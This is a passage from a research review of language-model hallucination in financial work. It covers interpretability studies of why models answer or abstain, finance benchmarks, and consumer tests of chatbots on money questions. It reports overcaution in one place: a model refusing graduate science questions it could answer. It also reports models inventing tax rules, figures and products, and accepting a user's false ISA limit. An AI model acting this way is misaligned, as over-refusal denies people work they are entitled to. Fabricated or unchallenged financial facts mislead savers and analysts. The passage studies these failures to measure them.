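Haiku also hallucinated without any steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known answer" features enough, Haiku abstained. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku said without any intervention that it could not confidently name a paper.

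A company's name could have the same effect. Suppose an analyst asks what dividend a world-famous carmaker paid in 1987 and supplies no document. The steps might be:

1. The chat markers activate the "can't answer" features.
2. The carmaker's name activates the "known answer" features, because the pretraining text mentions the company constantly.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model never learned the 1987 dividend.
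4. The model produces a figure of the usual size for a dividend.

The valve maker's name would suppress the model's tendency to abstain less than a familiar company's name would, so the model would be more likely to abstain when asked for the valve maker's 2011 dividend. This is an inference from the Karpathy case. None of the studies in this section tested a familiar company with an unknown figure.

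Errors on well-known subjects look different inside the model from other errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they attributed the error to an association with the name, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. Internally, these errors closely resembled correct recall.

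In Llama, these associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed. Other errors fell from 94% to 34%, so the model was more accurate overall when the name was familiar. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to abstain on one kind of error while keeping their correct answers, the models learned to abstain on 82% of the errors that did not depend on the name, but on only 33% of the associated ones.

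Models can also mistake one name for another. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested current models with slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the altered name for the real person in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%. This often helpfully corrects a typing error, but two companies with similar names may be different businesses. The results cover only the models' answers, so they do not show whether a "known answer" feature was responsible.

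Name recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because models also invent facts about companies that do not exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 15 kinds of question about invented subjects. When asked who runs "Dalete Systems", one model answered "Golan Vekstein".

How often a model invented an answer depended on the kind of question. For each kind, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converts the model's representation of a real subject into its representation of the answer. The better the formula worked, the more often the model invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The formula worked well for questions about which country a landmark is in and less well for questions about who a company's chief executive is. One possible reason is that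 the model can easily produce a country for any landmark, real or not, but Lu and colleagues stress that they have not shown this to be the cause.

### Models that answer by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei uses "confabulation" for any confident wrong answer, more broadly than Kim and colleagues did. The test had 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, including some on obscure facts that were probably in the training data.

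| Kind of question | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the training cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the training cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the training cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen abstained only on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong man. It apparently abstained because of the date in a question rather than any sign that it lacked the fact.

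Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for markers of each behaviour. One feature promotes the word "As", which typically begins Qwen's abstentions ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). It was active in every abstention and in 49% of the wrong answers. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers, and the features most closely linked to them reflected topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and abstains only as an exception, the reverse of the account for Claude and Gemma 2. The failure to find a marker for wrong answers is weak evidence on its own, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity and the search covered a single layer.

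Strengthening the "As" feature changed the first word of all 30 wrong answers that Kazei tested, but only about a third of the replies went on to abstain. The rest continued with an answer, much as "As of 2024" can introduce an invented fact. Forcing the reply to begin with the usual opening, without changing the model's internal numbers, gave about the same result. The feature therefore controls how the reply opens and is little evidence of whether the model has the fact. Ferrando and colleagues detected abstentions by matching stock phrases, so their figure of nearly 100% could include replies that went on to answer.

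On the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B abstained in 97.5% of the post-cutoff cases where it did not answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma 2 and suggests that post-training determines the default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports a similar split in its 2026 tests of name recognition, where some models abstained on little-known people while others always wrote a confident biography.

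A model's internal activity can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones even if the model never abstains. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested models from four families on real and invented Polish people and cities. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones fairly well from the model's activity before it answered. Yet only one of these four models, Gemma 4 12B, ever abstained, while the other three gave 1,600 answers each without abstaining.

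Steering confirmed that familiarity affects whether Gemma 4 abstains. Making 42 well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Making unknown and invented athletes seem familiar lowered abstention from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent but false biographies. Without steering, Gemma abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. Brzezinka did not test companies, so it is unclear which of these rates would better guide an analyst.

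### When the document lacks the answer

A different problem arises when an analyst asks for operating cash flow but supplies only an income statement. The model may know the company well but lack the evidence to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this case in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Each set also included answerable questions.

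Just before the first word of the reply, they calculated a margin between answering and abstaining:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, $A$ is the set of tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A $\Delta$ of zero or more indicates that the model is about to answer. This rule matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. On average, $\Delta$ was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

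The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Nguyen and colleagues could follow it through the layers. It grew in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained, but on those questions it then dropped sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the drop came later and was too small to make the model abstain.

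To find the components responsible, they then gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They found that a median of 5.2% of components mattered, and labelled some of these "commitment-promoting" and others "abstention-promoting".

Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate unsupported answers. In contrast, strengthening the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions.

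Removing the components labelled "commitment-promoting" should make a model abstain more, but it switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The way the gates are trained could explain this. A component that pushes towards abstention only on unanswerable questions helps to separate them from answerable ones, so its gate stays open and it receives the same label. Some components with this label may therefore detect missing evidence rather than promote commitment.

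Nguyen and colleagues' results support Anthropic's claim that a model can contain a signal for abstaining and still answer because other signals outweigh it. They fit less well with its claim that declining comes first and recognition then suppresses it, because in their results the tendency to answer builds up first. The two findings may be compatible, because the margin counts only each component's direct effect on the choice of the first word. It would miss an early "can't answer" signal that later layers have yet to turn into words. In Gemma 4, Brzezinka steered familiarity at layer 30 and found a separate signal for abstaining at layer 44.

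The models also contained more information about when to abstain than they used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the components they had identified and used it to decide when to abstain. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions left unanswered fell from 32% to 13%.

### From short questions to company filings

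Most of these models are far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, and most of the questions ask for a single fact. Kazei and Brzezinka also turned off Qwen3's written reasoning. A model that reasons before answering may detect missing information after it starts writing, so its internal state before the first word could matter less.

The method is harder to apply to long documents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the mechanism behind a prompt of tens of words, whereas an annual report can run to tens of thousands. Such a report also contains many figures that a model could mistake for the one requested, and a feature for unknown names would not prevent that.

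Unfamiliar tasks have received even less attention. Ferrando and Lindsey describe features that respond to names and topics, but neither looked for one that responds to an unfamiliar instruction.

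## Benchmarks of factual and numerical accuracy in finance

Studies of models' internal workings mostly use short questions about a single fact. Financial benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, are closer to an analyst's work because they ask about company figures and often supply long filings. Most score only the final answer, so they show how often a model fails but rarely why.

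The scores are hard to compare because the tasks differ. A model may have to recall a figure without any document, find it in a filing, notice that it is missing, or calculate it from statements covering several periods.

### Recalling a company's revenue

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 197,011 questions, each about the revenue of a named American-listed company in a given year. The questions covered 17,621 companies from 1980 to 2022, and the models received no documents. A program extracted the figure from each answer. A figure within 10% of the true revenue counted as right, any other figure counted as a hallucination, and answers without a figure formed a third category.

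GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models answered the full set. Llama-3-70B was right for 54.2% of companies in 2017 but only 6.3% in 1995, although American companies' filings have been online since 1995. The 10% margin is generous because a company's revenue often changes by less than that in a year, so a model can be scored as right for giving the previous year's figure.

The models were more accurate on large companies but also hallucinated more. When a company's stock market value was ten times higher, Llama-3-70B's odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times higher and its odds of a hallucination about 1.2 times higher. For GPT-4o, the factors were 2.5 and 1.1. Both odds can rise because the model abstains less. Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name suppresses abstention in Claude. These results fit that finding, but Shah and colleagues studied only the models' answers,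 so they cannot confirm the mechanism.

Their hallucination rate for each year has an unusual denominator, which excludes the right answers. If $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $A$ the number of abstentions, the rate is

$$\frac{W}{W+A}$$

A model that answers 50 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and abstains on 30 is wrong on 20% of all questions, but its rate by this measure is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. A model with a high rate usually gives a wrong figure instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, but most of its answers may still be correct.

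### The leading models of autumn 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. For newer ones, the best available measure is a general test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, which covers several economically relevant fields. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With $R$ as the number of right answers, the formula is

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{R-W}{R+W+A}$$

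The test deducts one point for a wrong answer, so by Kalai and colleagues' formula a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

Scores are now much higher. In Artificial Analysis' live ranking, *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which leaves about 10% for abstentions and incomplete answers. It was therefore wrong on about 24% of the questions it answered. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time.

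Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. Its index of 54 means it answered at most about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It leads because it gives fewer incorrect answers, even though it also gives fewer correct ones.

The rise since 2025 is only an approximate measure of progress, because the questions have changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test twice as much weight as avoiding hallucination.

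Safety refusals complicate such rankings because a model may refuse a question it could answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 55.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions when refusals counted as failures, and 93.2% when an older Claude model retried the questions Fable 5 had refused. The Claude entries in the AA-Omniscience ranking are labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement.

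### Finding the answer in a filing

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), an early test with supplied filings, tested 16 combinations of models and ways of supplying documents on 150 questions about public companies. GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered wrongly or declined to answer 81% of the questions. That figure combines hallucinations with abstentions, which have very different consequences for an analyst. *FinTral* (2024) separated correct, incorrect and failed answers on the same benchmark. Despite its name, *FinTral*'s "hallucinations index" is the share of financial terms that a model defined correctly, so a higher index is better.

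In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use tables to work out a figure missing from the text. They removed figures from sentences in the 2024 annual reports of 453 large American companies and gave the models the surrounding sentences and the tables. The main set has 2,406 removed figures. A program compared each answer with the original, allowing for rounding and different ways of writing the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91.9%, GPT-4.1 on 89.2% and Llama-3.3-70B on 37.0%.

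Many of these failures involved no invented figure, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as hallucinations that contradict the source. Gemini gave the right number in 97.8% of cases, so in nearly three quarters of its failures only the unit was wrong or missing. Llama often gave answers such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting the scale alone would have raised Llama's score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

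They also conclude that complex calculations are the main source of unreliability, even in the best models. The evidence for those models is thin, because the main set has only ten figures in the hardest category, which requires three or more items or several steps. Claude missed two of the ten and Gemini missed one. Gemini was also more accurate on calculations with two items (96.3% of 135) than on figures it only had to look up (91.8% of 1,606).

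The selection of questions may also inflate the leading models' scores. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that it could be determined from the supplied material, and then tested the same three models. They acknowledge that this filter may exclude the hardest cases.

### Explaining, comparing and tracking companies

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses filings by 43 companies to set questions that need longer answers. It has 2,500 questions for each of three tasks: explaining a detail in one passage, comparing companies, and tracking one company over several years. The researchers gave 17 models the questions with the relevant passages, and had human experts answer the same questions.

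Three language models judged the answers. A "partial" answer is factually sound but leaves out something important, an "incorrect" answer contains a factual error or contradiction, and a "failed" answer is empty or off-topic. The table gives each result as a share of the 2,500 questions.

| Who answered | Task | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | One passage | 43.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
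| GPT-5 with web search | Comparing companies | 43.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 with web search | Tracking over time | 43.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| Fin-R1 | One passage | 57.5% | 24.7% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Fin-R1 | Comparing companies | 3.3% | 22.2% | 59.9% | 14.6% |
| Fin-R1 | Tracking over time | 9.7% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 0.7% |
| Human experts | One passage | 92.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
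| Human experts | Comparing companies | 82.7% | 14.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Human experts | Tracking over time | 85.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts comes from incomplete answers. The "incorrect" column is a better guide to hallucination, though it also includes misreadings and arithmetic errors. GPT-5 made factual errors in 15% to 29% of its answers, and the experts made them in fewer than 3%.

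Fin-R1, a small model trained for financial reasoning, had the best score of all 17 models on single passages but failed almost completely at comparing companies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that financial tuning relies on single documents and teaches models to fill gaps with familiar patterns. That would support the claim in *FinGPT* about unfamiliar tasks. But the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a general model, also fell, from 43.5% to 2.4%. The comparison questions need an average of 5.6 passages, or about 15,000 words, so the length of the input could explain much of the drop.

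Accuracy was far lower when the models had to rely on retrieval. In samples of 500 questions per task, GPT-5's best results with the five highest-ranked passages were 26.2% for single passages, 10.8% for comparisons and 18.8% for tracking. The search software often missed the necessary evidence. These accuracy figures do not show whether the model then abstained or made something up.

### Recognising a hallucination

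*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect hallucinations in answers about financial filings. Each item has a question, an extract from a filing and an answer that is either faithful or hallucinated. A score therefore measures how well a model detects hallucinations, not how often it produces them. The extracts run to as many as 30,000 tokens, with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end.

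A checker can often identify the benchmark's hallucinated answers by their length. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs from the benchmark and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones had no more than 55. A program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would therefore be right about 75% of the time without reading the filing.

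Chen and colleagues then generated hallucinations of nine types and tested a detector on 4,086 examples. It classified 80.2% of them correctly, but the share of hallucinations it missed ranged from 5.3% for one type to 46.8% for another. Input length made no difference. A redesigned detector reached 95.6% accuracy, but its instructions are to compare the answer with the correct one, which an analyst checking a real answer would not have.

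### Questions that lack a necessary condition

Dai and colleagues' *RealFin*, the source of the bond question with the missing fall in yield, tests 15 models on 2,020 questions in English and Chinese. Of these questions, 842 lack a condition needed to answer them.

Most models did better on the English questions after the conditions were removed. GPT-5.1-mini went from 80.6% to 89.0% and DeepSeek-V3 from 73.6% to 86.3%. The scoring helps explain this odd result, because the altered questions still have an option that counts as right. For the bond question, that option is 25 basis points, the figure deleted from the text, so GPT-5.1-mini earned a point for its unfounded answer of 25.

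A second version is a better test because it replaces the supposedly right option with "none of the above". The five general-purpose models chose that answer for 57% to 72% of the English questions and 31% to 49% of the Chinese ones. Most of their other answers were presumably specific options that the questions did not support.

A model can choose the right answer by guessing. Fin-R1 chose "none of the above" for 84.5% of 367 English questions but correctly identified the missing condition in only 42.5%. For XuanYuan3-70B, another financial model, the figures were 84.7% and 8.4%. Some of the other results look doubtful because three models have exactly the same scores, to two decimal places, with and without the replaced option in both languages. This is very unlikely if the models answered two different sets of questions.

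*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, a benchmark in which some questions are incomplete, misspelled or worded by a non-expert, and in other cases the document is unsuitable or missing. A language model judged the answers of 24 models. OpenAI's o3-mini handled altered questions best but fabricated information in 41% of the tested cases. Palmyra-Fin, a financial model, was best at keeping to the evidence but failed to give robust answers in 17% of cases. The researchers work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin. Their results still illustrate a trade-off, since a model that is good at answering flawed questions may also answer questions that have no answer.

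Newer models may handle missing evidence much better. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asks models for a metric that does not appear in a long document. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. This commercial test has only 204 questions, and it is weak evidence about how models handle a real filing, where they may report one of several similar figures instead of the missing one.

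### Calculations across several periods

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, built FinIndices from the full financial statements of Chinese listed companies. The statements for one question can run to about 32,000 tokens. Of the 640 test questions, 483 require one figure and 157 require a table. The tables in the whole dataset average 7.75 figures each.

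Many questions require the model to combine figures from overlapping periods. Suppose the valve maker reports operating cash flow of €47 million for 2024, €20 million for the first half of 2024 and €25 million for the first half of 2025. Its cash flow for the 12 months to June 2025 is 47 − 20 + 25, or €52 million. A model that uses the wrong column will produce a plausible but false figure.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that four leading models of mid-2026 answered correctly, with and without the necessary formula in the prompt.

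| Model | One figure, with formula | One figure, without formula | Table, with formula | Table, without formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 |

Tong and colleagues attribute the lower scores without formulas to a lack of accounting knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but some financial measures have more than one accepted definition, and a model that used a different definition from the benchmark's would also be marked wrong.

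They also argue that having to produce a table uses up a model's capacity to reason. The scores do not establish this, because a table earns a point only if every figure is right:

$$S = \prod_{g} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{the answer contains a figure equal to } g\big)$$

Here $g$ runs over all the correct figures, and each factor is 1 if the figure is present and 0 otherwise. If a model has an independent 88.5% chance of getting each figure right, it will complete a table of average size about 39% of the time. That is Claude's score without formulas. At its 65.8% accuracy on single figures, it would complete about 4% of such tables. The errors within a table are probably not independent, and the questions differ, but the lower table scores alone are not evidence that models reason worse when they write tables.

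The formula also does not account for the position of each figure. A model that swapped the 2023 and 2024 columns would still get full marks, even though this is one of the errors that matter most in this kind of work.

For some questions, Tong and colleagues withheld a report needed to answer them, and the correct response was "Insufficient information". The main scores combine these questions with the others, so they do not measure a hallucination rate. Developers have since replaced the tested models.

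### Seven kinds of wrong number

A figure can be wrong for several reasons, and hallucination is only one of them. Suppose the valve maker's operating cash flow is €47 million this year and was €52 million last year. This year's figure is €38 million of net profit plus €21 million of depreciation, minus €12 million tied up in extra stock.

| Failure | Example | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
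| Invented value | The model reports €64 million, which is in none of the documents | Yes |
| Wrong period | It reports last year's €52 million as this year's figure | Yes, if the term covers real figures with unsupported labels |
| Wrong entity | It reports a competitor's €31 million as the valve maker's figure | Yes, on the same condition |
| Wrong scale or unit | It finds the right line but writes €47,000 | No, this is a conversion error |
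| Wrong sign | It adds the €12 million instead of subtracting it and reports €71 million | No, this is a calculation error |
| Right inputs, wrong arithmetic | It works out 38 + 21 − 12 as 49 | No, this is a calculation error |
| Unsupported trend | It sees only this year's statement and says that cash flow improved | Yes |

The benchmarks contain examples of several of these errors. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that correctly recalled two percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned them to the wrong years. Another credited one company with a different company's improvement in liquidity. A third invented the ratios it needed to compare two years and reached the opposite of the correct conclusion.

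Tong and colleagues asked a model to calculate the annual growth in a company's net assets. It compared the latest figure with the one from the start of the year instead of the one from a year earlier, and reported −3.25% instead of −4.22%. A smaller model misplaced a decimal point and gave −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

Some errors don't fit neatly into any of these categories. One sentence in the *FAITH* data describes a fund that acquired 90% of a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and concluded that the fund had paid $55.9 million. It had paid only $20.2 million, because a mortgage covered much of the purchase. Both models used a real figure and multiplied correctly, but nothing in the source supported the method.

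Researchers define hallucination differently. Shah and colleagues count any revenue figure that is off by at least 10% as a hallucination, whatever the cause. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark, separates answers that misuse sufficient evidence from answers invented when the evidence is missing. A lenient grader may accept a figure that is wrong only in scale. The same answers could therefore produce different hallucination rates.

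### Faulty keys, fallible judges and unknown costs

The reference answers can be wrong too. In *FinIndices*, experts checked and corrected the test questions but not the development questions, which are meant for use while building a system. With formulas supplied, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% on the test tables but only 26.6% on the development tables. Errors in the unchecked answers probably explain much of this gap. Benchmarks built automatically from filings without a similar check could make models look far worse than they are.

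Automated judges add their own errors. In *Fin-RATE*, GPT-5 was both a judge and a tested model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. Using three judges reduces the influence of each, but all three may miss the same plausible error.

Scoring answers by word overlap requires no judge but can reward false answers. Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*, used this method to score a competition on financial questions and warn that it does not measure factual correctness. If the reference answer is "Operating cash flow was €47 million", the answer "Operating cash flow was €64 million" matches five of the reference's six words and numbers and scores 83%. The competition's winning system averaged 31.2%.

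The same competition shows how easily questions leak. The organisers removed 152 of the 408 candidate questions because they matched ones already published with their answers, which developers may have used to train their models.

Even a benchmark scored without error would not show how often a firm's staff will encounter hallucinations, because that depends on what they ask. In *Fin-RATE*, GPT-5's error rates were 15.4% on questions about single passages and 28.6% on comparisons. At those rates, a firm that asks nine single-passage questions for every comparison could expect errors in about 17% of answers, or about 27% if the proportions were reversed. Tests of consumer chatbots can use questions closer to those customers ask.

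Benchmarks also barely account for how much harm an error would cause. Most give a wrong figure a score of zero whether it appears in a draft that a colleague will check or leads a fund to sell its shares in a company.

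## Tests, surveys and incidents from real use

Consumers are more likely to ask a chatbot about a pension, a debt or a tax rule than about a company filing. A software company and a consumer group have tested chatbots on such questions, and other companies have surveyed people who use AI for financial work or advice. This evidence is closer to everyday use than most benchmarks, but nearly all of it comes from organisations that sell an alternative to chatbots or a way of checking their output.

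### Saturn's test of 18 models

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) is the largest of the tests. Saturn, a British company, tested 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 121 questions about topics such as debt, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. It asked each model every question five times, because a model's answer to the same question can vary, and collected more than 10,000 answers.

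Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in service averaged 43% accuracy. They averaged 54% on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, and 12% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, scored 61% overall and 33% on the hard questions.

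Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The overall failure rate of 57% is consistent with a mix of about ten free models and seven paid ones. It therefore depends on which models Saturn chose and is not weighted by how many people use each one.

It also depends on a strict scoring rule. Saturn set criteria for each question, and an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs $k$ items and a model gets each one right with an independent probability $q$, its chance of passing is

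$$q^k$$

If errors were independent, a model that gets 90% of the items right would pass 43% of questions with eight required items and 12% of questions with 20. Real errors are not independent, and these item counts are invented to match Saturn's results. But a model with a 43% pass rate can still give answers that are mostly right.

A strict rule makes sense because a saver who learns about a tax relief but not its deadline may lose the relief. However, it is hard to know what a good score would be, since Saturn's published summary gives no result for human advisers on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues tested human experts in *Fin-RATE*, which made the models' scores much easier to interpret.

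The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also suggest that Saturn measured something different from most benchmarks. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* reports that the model failed 73% of the time, the second-worst result. Yet it was the best of 14 models at following combined instructions in *ComplexIF*, and it detected nearly every missing metric in *HALC-Bench*. One possible explanation is that its answers are shorter and so more likely to leave out a required item.

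### How much of the 57% is hallucination

Randall gives the share of failures for each of four types of error. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by the 57% failure rate.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Fabricated a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
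| Gave out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were therefore incomplete answers, in which every statement may have been true. About one answer in 29 failed because of a fabricated rule. The other failures presumably include calculation errors and missing warnings as well as false statements. If all of them were hallucinations, the hallucination rate would be about 24% of all answers, so the true rate is probably well below that and well above zero. This range assumes that each failed answer had one main fault, but an answer that left out a deadline and also invented a rule could be in either row.

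The individual hallucinations are just as varied. Claude invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Someone who believed this could end up with higher monthly repayments. A Gemini model assured a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, although it can.

Some models also recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first. This is common advice, but it is dangerous for someone behind on rent or council tax, who could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. The models misapplied a real general rule rather than inventing one.

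The most widely quoted error came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model that failed 82% of the time. It misstated a pension tax rule to a tester. A saver who followed the answer could have faced an estimated £17,500 tax charge, but the test did not measure how many people act on such answers.

Saturn sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which lose business if consumers rely on free chatbots instead. Its chief executive, Amal Jolly, used the results to call for regulation of the advice that AI models give. Saturn also chose the questions, the criteria and the rule that a single omission means failure, though its commercial interest does not make the counts wrong.

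### A question with a false allowance

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer group that sells no software to advisers, put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts rated 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The combined scores ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. These scores are not comparable with Saturn's 43%, because they include partial credit and most of the subjects were unrelated to finance.

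One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British savings or investment account with tax-free returns, and the annual limit on payments in was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could lead a saver to pay in too much, which breaks the tax authority's rules.

Banks, newspapers and government pages constantly repeat the limit, so it is a familiar fact, and the statistical theory does not explain why a model would get it wrong. The question is difficult because the user has supplied a false figure that the model has to contradict. The error resembles the car wash example from Hu and colleagues, in which models overlooked the decisive detail. However, one question cannot establish the cause, and Which? would have needed to test many false premises to estimate how often chatbots accept them.

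In a later test limited to personal finance, Which? put 15 questions to the free versions of five tools. Its researchers gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy. Gemini earned 67% of the available marks, and ChatGPT and Perplexity each earned 58%. These percentages are average marks, so they do not show how many answers were wrong.

ChatGPT named a product that does not exist when asked for the best savings rates. Most of the other errors that Which? describes had some basis in fact. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed users to a pensions service that had closed. When a question about travel insurance did not mention Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote that insurers look at the previous 60 to 180 days of a customer's medical history. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five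 years. ChatGPT had cited American websites for its answer.

The tools did better when the missing information was about the user. The consumer group Which? asked them how much it could borrow for a mortgage, without giving an income. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for salary and deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only for salary. An analyst would likewise want a tool to ask for a figure that is missing from a page of accounts.

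Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, which is reasonable because a few errors can shift the average a lot in such a small test. OpenAI reported different results when it ran its own tests with ChatGPT's web search turned on. This is reasonable too, since search should fix many outdated answers. Which? also has a commercial interest, because it sells financial guidance for £49 a year and free chatbots compete with it.

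### Advice in response to people's own prompts

Saturn and Which? wrote their own questions, whereas customers often leave out details or ask vague questions. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking an AI model for advice. The researchers then simulated each person's lifetime finances with and without that advice. Overall, people who followed it would have ended up with more savings.

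The model tended to recommend saving more, investing in shares and taking less risk with age. It did worse with complicated events such as losing a job. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* adds that the model let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them, and that its advice varied with how people worded their prompts.

These results are compatible with Saturn's, because an answer that recommends saving more but leaves out an annual limit would fail Saturn's test and could still leave the saver better off. The simulation is a better guide to whether broad advice helps on average, but it provides little evidence about rare, expensive mistakes such as a misstated pension tax rule. Because its outcomes are simulated, it also does not show what people did with the advice.

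### Finance professionals who suspect an error got through

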